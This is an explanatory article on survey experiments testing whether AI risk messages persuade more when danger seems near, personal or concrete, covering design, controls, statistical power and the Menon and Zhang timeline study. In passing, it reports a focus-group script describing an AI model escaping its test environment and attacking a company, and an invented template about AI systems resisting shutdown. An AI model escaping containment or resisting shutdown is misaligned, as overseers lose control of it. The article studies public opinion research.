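# Survey experiments on whether AI risk messages work better when the danger is near, local, personal or concrete

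## What the experiments vary and what they measure

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have used survey experiments to find out how the public responds to warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). In a survey experiment, respondents read randomly assigned texts and then all answer the same questions. Several of these experiments provide evidence on whether telling people that dangerous AI is close makes them more worried or more willing to support policy. The dangers range from the loss of office jobs to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

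A "close" danger can mean one that is soon, nearby or likely to affect the reader personally. Worry and support for policy are also separate responses, and one can change without the other. Researchers therefore have to choose which kind of closeness to vary and which response they expect to change.

### Four things a message can change

A writer can make a danger seem closer by changing its date, its place or the person it affects, and can also describe it more concretely. The sentences below are invented.

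| What changes | Distant or vague version | Near or concrete version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | AI able to do most office work will arrive in 2060. | AI able to do most office work will arrive in 2028. |
| Place | An AI-directed cyberattack could shut down hospitals in another country. | An AI-directed cyberattack could shut down hospitals in your county. |
| Person affected | AI could take over the work of insurance clerks. | AI could take over the work that you do. |
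| Concreteness | AI could do serious harm in hospitals. | An AI system could alter the doses in a hospital's records, and nurses would give patients the wrong amounts. |

Nearness is how close a message places a danger in time, in space or to the respondent personally. Concreteness is how specifically the message describes what happens, to whom and how. Campaign material often combines the two, but a writer can describe an event in 2060 in minute detail or warn only of "serious disruption" next year. The sentence about hospital records is concrete but gives no date or town.

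Real messages tend to change several of these at once. The sample video script in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a political polling firm, opens with a forecast for the next five years and then turns to the viewer's own job. It also mentions foreclosures, blames large corporations and promises a guaranteed new job to anyone AI displaces. If viewers like the script, the reason could be the five-year time frame, the personal threat, the blame placed on corporations or the promise of a job.

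### Why campaigners expected nearness to work

The expectation comes from research on psychological distance, which is how far an event feels from one's own here and now. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, distinguished four kinds: distance in time, distance in space, social distance (it happens to strangers) and hypotheticality (it may never happen). They argued that people think about distant events more abstractly. Campaigners reasoned further that an early date or a familiar victim should make a danger easier to picture, that a danger people can picture should worry them more, and that worried people should want the government to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, argued that warnings of extinction fail partly because nobody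 has a personal experience to attach them to, and recommended talking about jobs and children instead. Each step in the campaigners' reasoning is an empirical claim. For example, a reader who finds an early date hard to believe may feel that the event is closer in time but less likely to happen.

### Random assignment and the size of an effect

Suppose that 1,500 people take a survey and are randomly assigned to three groups of 500, which researchers call arms. One arm reads that AI able to do most office work will arrive in 2028, another reads the same text with the year 2060, and the control arm reads something unrelated, such as a text about gardening. (In some experiments the control arm reads nothing.) Everyone then rates their worry about AI from 0 to 100. Because assignment is random, the arms should contain similar mixes of ages, temperaments and occupations. If average worry differs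 by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference.

Suppose average worry is 52 in the control arm, 56 in the 2060 arm and 57 in the 2028 arm. The 2028 text then raised worry by 5 points over the control. Whether that is a lot depends on how widely the answers vary, so researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of that spread. If the SD is 25 points, the effect is 5/25, or 0.20 SD. This lets researchers compare a result on a 100-point scale with one on a 7-point scale. For yes-or-no questions, they more often report the change in percentage points.

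Another 1,500 people would give slightly different averages. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: if researchers repeated the whole survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For two arms of 500 and an SD of 25, the margin on either side of the estimate is

1.96 × 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 3.1 points.

The interval for the 2028 text's effect relative to the control arm is therefore 1.9 to 8.1 points, or 0.08 to 0.32 SD. It excludes zero, which is reasonable evidence that the text raised worry. But worry was only 1 point higher with the 2028 text than with the 2060 text, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.1, so the nearer date may have raised worry a little, lowered it a little, or had no effect. Only this second comparison tests the effect of nearness. The comparison with the control arm measures the effect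 of reading about job-replacing AI at all, and is easily misreported as evidence for the early date.

The size of an effect depends on what the treatment is compared with, and the choice of comparison can more than double it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about how a public problem would disrupt their own lives, with an AI system offering suggestions as they typed. The problems were cuts to science funding in one study and a cyberattack on satellites in another, so the results apply to AI risk only by analogy. In the science study, with 1,007 participants, writing the story made the issue feel 0.36 SD closer than reading an expert-written story did (95% interval 0.22 to 0.49). Compared with using the same software to write about an unrelated topic, it made the issue feel 0.80 SD closer (0.66 to 0.94).

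Some tests of AI messages have no random assignment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that a political research firm held in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their moment-by-moment reactions to what they heard. The first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies. The second replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and the firm saw a sizable persuasive effect. The story may well have had that effect, but the firm also replaced one of its other arguments and added an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Those edits, or differences between the groups that heard each script, could also explain some of the improvement.

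### Five outcomes

The questions that follow the text matter as much as the text. They fall into five kinds.

Belief measures cover whether respondents think a harm will come, and when. In an experiment that varies the predicted date of AI's arrival, asking respondents when they expect AI to arrive also serves as a manipulation check, a test of whether the text changed the belief it was meant to change. If respondents who read "2028" and those who read "2060" expect AI in the same year, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of expecting AI sooner.

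Worry is how much the prospect troubles people, and it depends heavily on what they are asked about. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research found that 79% of Americans were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. When the question left out AI, only 52% were concerned about a job loss in the family within a year, even though this broader question includes jobs lost to AI. Naming a cause seems to raise concern by itself, so a survey's wording can create some of the worry it measures.

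Policy support is stated agreement with a particular measure, and it often starts high. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* draws on a poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. The institute is an advocacy group and respondents only had to agree or disagree, which probably inflates the totals. Even so, when support starts this high, a message can't raise it much.

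A message can also affect support for action in general differently from support for specific measures. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and showed some of them a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The share in the control arm was 64%, which implies an SD of about 48 points and an effect of about 0.14 SD. But when respondents chose from a list of policies, support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly and by similar amounts after every statement, including the optimistic one.

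Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. It can be very low even when belief in disaster is common. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% named AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Earlier that year, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had gained more importance over the preceding year than any other issue.

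Action means steps such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or giving money, but most surveys ask only whether people would take them. Battiston and colleagues offered respondents real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. The researchers could not match signatures to experimental groups, so their experimental results are about stated intentions.

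### Why one outcome can move without the others

The pessimistic statement that raised demand for intervention did not significantly change respondents' willingness to sign a petition. Nor did any of the statements change how likely respondents thought they were to lose their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues took this as a sign that people were reacting to the prospects of the whole economy rather than to their own. If so, a message can increase support for policy without making people feel more at risk themselves.

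An issue can also come to feel closer without a similar change in policy attitudes. In the two studies by Ashkinaze and colleagues, personal storytelling made the issue feel closer than the expert-written story did, by 0.36 SD for science funding and 0.38 SD for satellites. Policy attitudes rose by 0.16 SD for science funding and 0.54 SD for satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on attitudes to science funding was 0.10 SD, with an interval that included zero. The researchers suspect that opinions on science funding were more settled, because the topic had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the preceding two years and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's answers. This is plausible, but the second study also replaced the first study's two attitude questions with seven new ones, so the two attitude effects are not strictly comparable.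 Menon and Zhang, who told different groups different arrival dates for job-replacing AI, found that their messages taken together raised concern but did not change policy preferences, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

Part of the reason may be that people respond to a personal threat by looking for something they can do themselves. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, some of the participants who wrote about science funding complained that they had become absorbed in their own predicament in the story and lost sight of funding as a public matter.

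People may also support AI policies for reasons other than fear. Participants in the first round of Engagious dial tests backed all six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If someone already wants AI companies to report dangerous incidents, perhaps because they distrust the companies, a message that makes the danger feel closer has no room to increase their support. Acting also takes more time or effort than holding an opinion, even if only the minute it takes to sign.

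### Who runs the tests

Academic researchers mostly want to know how public opinion works, and a finding of no effect can be useful to them. For example, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) addresses a dispute among critics of AI over whether talk of doomsday draws attention away from present problems.

Advocacy groups want to know which version of a message will get people to act, so they use different methods. The Seismic Foundation showed 1,063 Americans several messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. This ranks the messages against one another but doesn't show whether any of them changes a reader's mind.

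Political research firms work for campaigns and may measure success by votes. Blue Rose Research pooled experiments on more than a thousand videos and plotted how much each one increased support for Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with its own positions on technology policy, calls Blue Rose's deck a Democratic Party messaging document. That is a fair description of the deck's purpose, but it does not make the experiments wrong. The difficulty for a reader interested in AI risk is that a video can win votes for a party without making anyone more worried about AI.

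## Writing messages that differ only in nearness

To test the effect of nearness alone, a researcher needs two messages that give readers different ideas of how close a danger is but the same ideas about everything else. This is hard even when the texts are identical except for a year, because readers may still form different views of who made the forecast, how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone could prevent it.

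### What a change of date brings with it

Methodologists call two versions of a text "information equivalent" if they change only the belief under study. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed how easily a small change of wording breaks this condition. They told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, described it as either a democracy or "not a democracy", and asked whether they supported using force against it. They also asked about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth, main religion and oil reserves. When the text mentioned none of these features, the two groups answered all ten questions differently. Those told it was a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly Christian country that traded with the United States. If they were also less willing to support force, any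 of those features could be the reason.

Readers probably draw similar inferences from the date in an AI forecast, including whether to believe it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when the public and experts expect AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The public's median answer was 2037, and the experts' was 2030. Someone who expects that in 2037 will struggle to believe that AI will take over most office work in 2028. Yet in an older survey, reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) was only two years away. The surveys asked about different things at different times, but together they suggest that 2028 will seem much too early to some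 readers and about right to others. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang found that only the latest of their three dates significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it was more believable.

The date may also change what kind of AI readers imagine. AI that arrives in 2028 has to closely resemble the systems they already use, while AI in 2050 could be almost anything, so the later date may suggest a more dangerous technology. But losing a job within two years leaves little time to retrain, which makes the early date look worse. These two effects could cancel out, and the researcher would then see no difference between the groups even though the date had affected how readers judged the danger.

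An early date also leaves less time for governments to act. Some readers will want emergency measures, and others will conclude that it is too late for a law to help. Both groups may be equally worried but give opposite answers about policy.

The effect of changing the date also depends on the reader's age. A 58-year-old accountant who reads that AI will do most office work in 2050 expects to be retired by then, so the later date removes the personal threat for her. For a 25-year-old, it only postpones the threat.

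Whether these side effects are a problem depends on the question. Dafoe and colleagues say that researchers should hold fixed the beliefs about features that the factor under study could not affect in the real world. The competence of the forecasters is one such feature, because it doesn't depend on the year in which AI really arrives. Time to prepare does depend on that year, so a researcher who held it fixed would remove some of the effect under study. A campaigner who only wants to know whether to print 2028 or 2050 on a leaflet can ignore the side effects, since random assignment is enough to compare those two leaflets. They become a problem when someone reads the result as a finding about nearness in general.

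### Swapping extinction for job loss

Some campaign tests treat job loss as the near danger and extinction as the distant one, but the two also differ in many other ways. Most people know somebody who has lost a job, and many who lose one find another. Governments have familiar remedies, such as benefits and retraining. Extinction would be permanent, and many people find it hard to take seriously. If the job message does better, its nearness is only one of several possible explanations.

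Extinction need not be more distant than job loss, since a forecaster can predict it for 2030 and it would kill the reader wherever she lived. The choice of outcome questions can also skew the comparison. Income support is a sensible response to job loss but useless against extinction, so one message may score higher on a general index of "support for AI policy" simply because of the policies on the list.

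A researcher interested in two harms can write messages about each that differ only in the date. Comparing the dates for the same harm then tests the effect of nearness, while comparing the harms tests the combined effect of everything that differs between them.

### Holding the rest of the text fixed

Here are two invented templates, one for job loss and one for loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop.

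> A panel of AI researchers expects that by [2028 / 2050] AI systems will be able to do most office work. Many clerks, accountants and programmers could lose their jobs. The panel based its forecast on the pace of progress so far.

> A panel of AI researchers expects that by [2028 / 2050] AI systems will be able to resist being shut down. People could lose control of power grids, banks and weapons. The panel based its forecast on the pace of progress so far.

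Within each template, only the year changes. The source, length and cautious "could" stay the same, and the text avoids phrases such as "just two years away", which would add alarm as well as information. The templates also share a source and structure, but editing cannot make losing a job and losing a power grid equally serious.

Researchers can add details to both versions so that readers fill in fewer of their own. If both versions list the same tasks that the AI can and cannot do, readers have less room to imagine a stronger system in 2050. Dafoe and colleagues tested this strategy by telling respondents about the nuclear country's trade, alliances and military strength. The two groups' beliefs about trade and alliances moved closer together, but their beliefs about the country's region, wealth and religion stayed far apart. Telling respondents that the situation was general, and not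 about a specific country in the news, did little.

Extra details can also backfire. Suppose both versions of an AI text say that no government has passed a law to deal with the problem. This is easy to believe of 2028, but a reader of the 2050 version has to explain two decades of inaction, and may decide that governments are hopeless or that the danger was never serious.

Dafoe and colleagues had more success when an accident decided how the story ended. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either died, after which the army took power, or survived, in which case the democracy survived too. Because the outcome depended on luck, readers had less reason to infer anything else about the country, and most of the differences in background beliefs shrank considerably. It is harder to use an accident to explain different AI dates. A fire at a chip factory might delay AI by a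 year, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 22. A researcher could instead say that a computer had picked one forecast at random from a group of equally qualified experts, and show 2028 to half the respondents and 2050 to the rest. That should discourage guesses about why the survey quotes this particular forecast. It would also remind readers that experts disagree, which would probably weaken the date's influence on what they expect.

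Imperfectly matched messages can still give the right answer. In the nuclear weapons experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy whichever version of the text they read. But the researchers needed the better-controlled version to know that the others had given the right answer.

### Choosing a control

The control determines what a difference in worry means. The table uses the 2028 job-loss text as the treatment.

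| What the control arm reads | What the difference from the 2028 text measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of the whole exercise: reading a text, thinking about AI, hearing a forecast and seeing the year |
| An unrelated text of the same length | The effect of the AI message as a whole, without the effect of reading as such |
| The same forecast with no year | The effect of replacing whatever date readers had assumed with 2028 |
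| The same forecast with 2050 | The effect of giving 2028 instead of 2050 |

A control arm without a message is inexpensive to run and resembles ordinary life, because most people have not just read about AI. An unrelated text keeps the task similar across arms, but the choice of text matters because a recipe may relax people and a story about traffic deaths may upset them. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers use such texts inconsistently and recommended averaging over many. They generated 5,000 with GPT-2, an early language model, and used them in two experiments with 2,975 people. A smaller team could rotate through a dozen short texts so that no single one determines the result.

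An undated forecast has a weakness as the baseline for a test of dates. Readers who expected AI in 2045 will move their estimate earlier when they see 2028, while those who expected it in 2027 may move theirs later, so the average mixes opposite shifts. *Steering clear of experimental economics hazards*, a blog post on experimental design, therefore advises comparing two informed groups, one told a high number and one told a low number, which for AI dates could be 2050 and 2028. This comparison cannot show whether either message worries people more than no message would, so a campaign that also wants to know that needs a third group that gets no message.

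### Checking what readers took from the text

Besides the manipulation check on when respondents expect AI to arrive, it helps to ask which year the text gave. Kane and Barabas (2019), in *No Harm in Checking*, call this a factual manipulation check, an objective question about a key element of the experiment. If most respondents remember "2028" but still expect AI in 2040, they read the forecast but did not accept it. If they cannot remember the year, they may never have taken it in. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* explains that inattentive respondents tend to pull the estimated effect towards zero. A finding of no effect is therefore hard to interpret without a recall question.

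Researchers sometimes leave out factual checks because they fear disturbing the experiment. In four replication studies, Kane and Barabas found little evidence that the position of a factual check altered the treatment effects. Placing it straight after the outcome questions did not lower the share of people who passed, so the questions on worry and policy can safely come first. They may also worry that a question about dates will reveal the study's purpose and lead people to answer to please the researcher. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them what the researchers were looking for did not change the effects.

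The main analysis should keep everyone, including people who fail the check. Suppose 10% of the 2050 arm and 25% of the 2028 arm get the year wrong, because some people find 2028 ridiculous and skim the rest. If those people are less worried about AI than average, deleting them raises average worry in the 2028 arm even if the text worried nobody. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (Varaine, 2023) describes a real experiment with fictional news stories about economic decline or prosperity, in which dropping such people seemed to confirm a hypothesis that is probably false. A researcher who wants to study attentive readers separately can measure attention beforehand with a mock vignette, a practice text followed by factual questions, because the experimental text can't influence answers people gave before they saw it.

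Dafoe and colleagues also recommend placebo tests, which are questions about beliefs that the text should not have changed. In a date experiment, one could ask how experienced readers think the panel members are. If readers of the 2028 text think them less experienced, the early date has made the forecast less credible, and the experiment probably understates the effect of nearness. If both groups give the same answers, that is reassuring only about this particular belief.

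The belief check also helps readers interpret the size of an effect. Suppose that readers of the 2028 text expect AI in 2036 on average, and readers of the 2050 text expect it in 2040. The 22-year difference between the stated dates has then produced only a 4-year difference in expectations. If worry differs by 1 point out of 100, that is 0.25 points per year of difference in expectations. This calculation is valid only if the stated date affects worry solely by changing when people expect AI. If the 2028 date also makes the panel look foolish, the result mixes that effect with the effect of expecting AI sooner.

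### Fixing the main comparison in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publicly filing its plan before they collect data. The plan should state the sample size, the rules for excluding participants, and the main comparison, such as worry ratings on the 0-to-100 scale for the 2028 message against those for the 2050 message.

The number of possible tests grows quickly as a study adds message features and outcomes. With two dates and two harms, a researcher can test the effect of the date, the effect of the harm, and whether the date matters more for one harm than for the other. Running these three tests on five outcomes makes 15 tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Outcomes such as worry and belief usually move together, which lowers the figure somewhat, but a researcher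 who chooses which result to emphasize after seeing the data will still often find a significant one.

A preregistered plan shows that the researcher chose the comparison before seeing the answers. It doesn't make the texts better matched, so the comparison can still be badly confounded.

### How many people the test needs

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance of finding. For two groups of n1 and n2 people, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success (known as 80% power), it is

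2.8 × SD × √(1/n1 + 1/n2).

Multiplying the square root by the SD gives the standard error, which also sets the width of a confidence interval. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, the estimate will be significant about 80% of the time.

An invented experiment has 2,400 people in four equal groups, one for each combination of date (2028 or 2050) and harm (job loss or loss of control). The last column is in points on a hypothetical 100-point worry scale with an SD of 25.

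| Comparison | People in each group | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 against 2050, both harms combined | 1,200 and 1,200 | 0.11 SD (2.9 points) |
| 2028 against 2050, job loss only | 600 and 600 | 0.16 SD (4.0 points) |
| Difference between the harms in the effect of the date | Four groups of 600 | 0.23 SD (5.7 points) |

Statisticians call the first row a main effect and the last an interaction. The interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, each uncertain. It combines four averages of 600 people each, so the square root becomes √(4/600), twice the √(2/1,200) of the main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction of 0.11 SD would require 9,600 respondents.

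Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which makes them even harder to detect. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumed that a typical interaction is half the size of the main effect. In the invented experiment, the date effect would then be about 0.14 SD for one harm and 0.09 SD for the other. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take 38,400 people. With 2,400, the chance of detecting it is about 10%, and statistically significant estimates would on average be more than three times too large. Gelman warned particularly against designing a study around a main effect, failing to find it and then using interactions to "bail you out".

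The factor of 16 depends on that assumption, as Gelman (2023) stressed in a follow-up. If the date matters for job loss but not for loss of control, the interaction is twice the main effect and the two are equally easy to detect. Even then, 2,400 people may be too few. If the true date effect is 0.16 SD for job loss and zero for loss of control, the experiment has 80% power to detect the effect within the job-loss groups but only 51% power to show that the date effect differs between the two harms. The research-methods blog Data Colada derives the general rule that showing an effect disappears under a new condition takes at least twice as many people per group as finding the effect did.

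Data Colada also describes a common way of claiming an interaction without testing for one. Suppose the 2028 date raises worry by 0.14 SD for job loss, which is significant, and by 0.08 SD for loss of control, which isn't. A researcher who concludes from this that nearness works for jobs but not for loss of control hasn't tested the difference between the two effects. That difference is 0.06 SD, with a standard error of 0.08, so the data are compatible with the date mattering equally for both.

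Researchers can gain some precision without recruiting more people by also measuring worry before respondents read the text and adjusting for it. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, every figure in the table falls by about 29%, to 0.08 SD for the main effect of date and 0.16 SD for the interaction. The drawback is that every respondent has thought about AI before reading the message.

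## Changing the stated arrival date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave groups of Americans different arrival dates for transformative AI, meaning AI able to replace human workers across a wide range of occupations. On the whole, the groups given early dates were no more worried about their jobs and no more supportive of government action, although we would expect both if nearness in time mattered.

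### What people read and answered

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a vignette in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this kind of AI would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060, which were then about two, six and 36 years away.

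The fourth group was the control. UC Merced, Menon's university, said it received no timeline information, which could mean an undated vignette or no vignette at all. A comparison with the control may therefore show the effect of the date alone or of the whole message. This ambiguity doesn't affect comparisons among the three dated groups.

Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and stated how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and gave their views on several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), limits on automation, funding for job retraining and more funding for AI research.

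In the abstract on UC Merced's website, Menon and Zhang wrote that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. When they pooled the three groups given an arrival date and compared them with the control group, the messages raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy preferences. The university called the rise modest but gave no figure.

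Baobao Zhang had reported a similar policy result before. Her Syracuse University staff profile lists a 2022 paper called *No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences*.

### Conflicting accounts of the main result

According to the abstract, shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss. The university's article on the study says that shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, but later says that people who expected imminent breakthroughs because of the text they read were not significantly more alarmed than people given distant dates.

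The most likely explanation is that the university's writer confused two comparisons. People who read any of the three messages, including the ones with early dates, were probably a little more worried than the control group. But people who read an early date were not reliably more worried than people who read a late one. Only the second comparison tests the effect of nearness, and the abstract and the later passage in the article give the same result for it.

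The article is also unclear about the manipulation check, which asked respondents when they expected automation. It reports that the timelines did not "meaningfully alter" people's views on when job losses would come, but also that people who had read about rapid progress in AI expected automation somewhat sooner. Both can be true if the shift was small. Menon and Zhang described Americans' beliefs about automation as stubborn.

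A small shift in beliefs limits what the experiment can show. Suppose that expecting AI one year sooner raises worry by 0.01 SD, so expecting it 20 years sooner raises worry by 0.2 SD. If readers of the 2026 text expected AI only two years sooner than readers of the 2060 text, average worry in the two groups would differ by just 0.02 SD, and detecting that would take about 39,000 people in each group. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that putting an early date in a short text does little, but much weaker evidence about people who really come to expect AI soon, whether from using it at work or from years of news coverage.

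### How small an effect the study could find

If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the previous section's formula for the minimum detectable effect gives the figures below. The last column shows the chance that the study would detect a true effect of 0.10 SD. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, that is a change of 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | People in each group | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of finding an effect of 0.10 SD |
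|---|---|---|---|
| One date against another, or one date against the control | 610 and 610 | 0.16 SD | 42% |
| 2026 and 2030 together against 2060 | 1,220 and 610 | 0.14 SD | 52% |
| All three dates together against the control | 1,830 and 610 | 0.13 SD | 57% |

For comparison, Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic statement about automation and AI raised demand for political intervention by about 0.14 SD. An experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would detect an effect that large about 69% of the time when comparing two individual groups, and about 85% of the time when comparing the control group with all three message groups combined.

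If the pooled messages' estimated effect on support for a basic income were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.09 SD, or about 4.6 percentage points either way on an evenly split question. For a comparison between two single dates, it would be about 5.6 points either way. A finding of no effect would therefore rule out an early date winning over a tenth of the public, but not a gain of two points.

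### Did 2060 worry people more than 2026?

The oddest result is that only the message with the latest date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* turned this into a claim that the 2060 forecast generated more worry than the 2026 one. That may be true of the averages in this sample, but it doesn't follow from the significance tests, and it may not be true of Americans in general.

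The error resembles the one Data Colada describes, but involves two messages instead of two harms. Suppose worry was 0.13 SD above the control in the 2060 group and 0.07 SD above it in the 2026 group. With 610 people in each group, an effect has to reach about 0.11 SD to be significant, so only the 2060 message has a significant effect. But the difference between the two messages is only 0.06 SD, which is not significant because it would also have to reach about 0.11 SD.

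Split results of this kind are common in experiments with several groups. Suppose all three messages raise worry by 0.10 SD, so the date makes no difference. If researchers repeated the experiment many times with groups of 610, one or two of the messages, but not all three, would raise worry significantly above the control in about half of the runs. Exactly one would do so in about 27% of the runs. (These figures account for the shared control group.) Someone who looked only at which dates had significant effects would then come up with a reason why that date was special, when the difference was due to chance.

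The university reported that people given imminent dates were not significantly more alarmed than people given distant ones, but it did not report that they were significantly less alarmed.

ScienceBlog also said the question was about losing a job within the next decade. If that is right, the 2060 result is hard to explain as a response to the date, because learning that job-replacing AI is 36 years away should, if anything, make people less worried about the next ten. It seems more likely that people reacted to the idea of AI replacing nurses and programmers and paid little attention to the year.

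### Chance, disbelief and prior beliefs

Chance alone could have produced the 2060 result. The university's article mentions at least eight outcomes: two expected dates, confidence in them, worry and four policies. Comparing each of three messages with the control on eight outcomes takes 24 tests. If no message had affected anything, about one of the 24 would still be significant at the 5% level unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. And if every message had a small effect, as the pooled result suggests, it would be quite ordinary for only one message to have a statistically significant effect.

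The university's article suggests that people may have found 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption. Disbelief would then have to explain the 2030 result as well as the 2026 one, because the 2030 message did not significantly raise worry either. This explanation is still a guess because, as Menon and Zhang acknowledged, their design did not test how the credibility of expert forecasts affects people's reactions.

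Asking respondents how credible they found the forecast would help, but people who find a 2026 forecast credible probably worried more about AI to begin with, so their greater worry couldn't be attributed to the message. A better test would also randomly vary credibility, by telling half of the people given each date that the same forecasters had been right about earlier advances in AI. If disbelief weakens the effect of early dates, this information should raise worry more in the 2026 group than in the 2060 group. Detecting that interaction would require far more than 2,440 people.

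Readers' prior expectations could also matter, because a date is news only to someone who expected a different one. The table shows how the text would affect three hypothetical readers who fully believed it.

| What the reader expected | After reading "2026" | After reading "2060" |
|---|---|---|
| AI that replaces workers in 2028 | Expects it 2 years sooner | Expects it 32 years later |
| AI that replaces workers in 2045 | Expects it 19 years sooner | Expects it 15 years later |
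| AI will never replace workers | Expects it almost at once | Expects it in 36 years |

All three readers would find 2026 more alarming than 2060, so prior beliefs alone can't explain why the later date would work better. Some people would also have to disbelieve the earlier date. Someone who thinks AI will never replace workers may dismiss 2026 as hype but accept that it could happen by 2060, and so move from "never" to "one day". If enough people respond this way, a late date could worry the public more than an early one.

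A researcher could check this by asking people what arrival date they expect before they read anything, then testing whether the 2060 message works mainly on those who answer "never". Menon and Zhang surveyed people only once and acknowledged that they could not track changes in individuals' perceptions. For now, chance is the simplest of the three explanations because it assumes nothing about what readers believed, so campaigners have no good reason to start using distant dates.

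### What people already expected

How many people answer "never" depends heavily on the question. The AIMS survey (AI, Morality, and Sentience), which repeatedly questions a representative sample of US adults, is at one extreme. The median forecast mentioned earlier, that artificial general intelligence was only two years away, comes from its 2023 wave. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a paper based on the survey, found that people expected sentient AI (AI with experiences of its own) increasingly soon. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the public's timelines were shorter than those of prediction markets and expert surveys.

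Swedes surveyed a few months after Menon and Zhang's experiment gave very different answers. For *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 completed the survey online or on paper. The researchers asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. About 72% said it would not, and only 13% expected it within ten years.

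If Menon and Zhang's respondents thought like the AIMS sample, the 2026 message roughly matched what they already believed, so it might not have worried them much more than before. If they thought like the Swedes, the message contradicted their beliefs outright, and it might not have worried them much because they didn't find it credible. A campaigner would need to respond differently in each case.

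Differences between Swedes and Americans may explain part of the gap between the surveys, but the wording probably explains a good deal of it. "All types of jobs" brings to mind plumbers, surgeons and kindergarten teachers. "Artificial general intelligence" has no agreed meaning, and someone who has watched a chatbot write an essay and pass an exam may think it has nearly arrived. The Swedish answers suggest that people took the question about jobs very literally. About 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control at some point, while only 28% expected machines that could do every job as well as a person. This looks backwards to an AI researcher, because superintelligence is supposed to be the more advanced of the two, but people can easily imagine a machine that outwits governments and can't do a plumber's job.

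Wording has a large effect on experts' answers too. Fors Connolly and colleagues point to a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers one of two similar questions. Those asked about machines outperforming humans at all tasks, and doing so more cheaply, gave a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked about the full automation of all occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116. The 69-year gap is twice the gap between Menon and Zhang's earliest and latest dates. Fors Connolly and colleagues think their own question, which resembles the one about occupations, may have made their respondents more skeptical.

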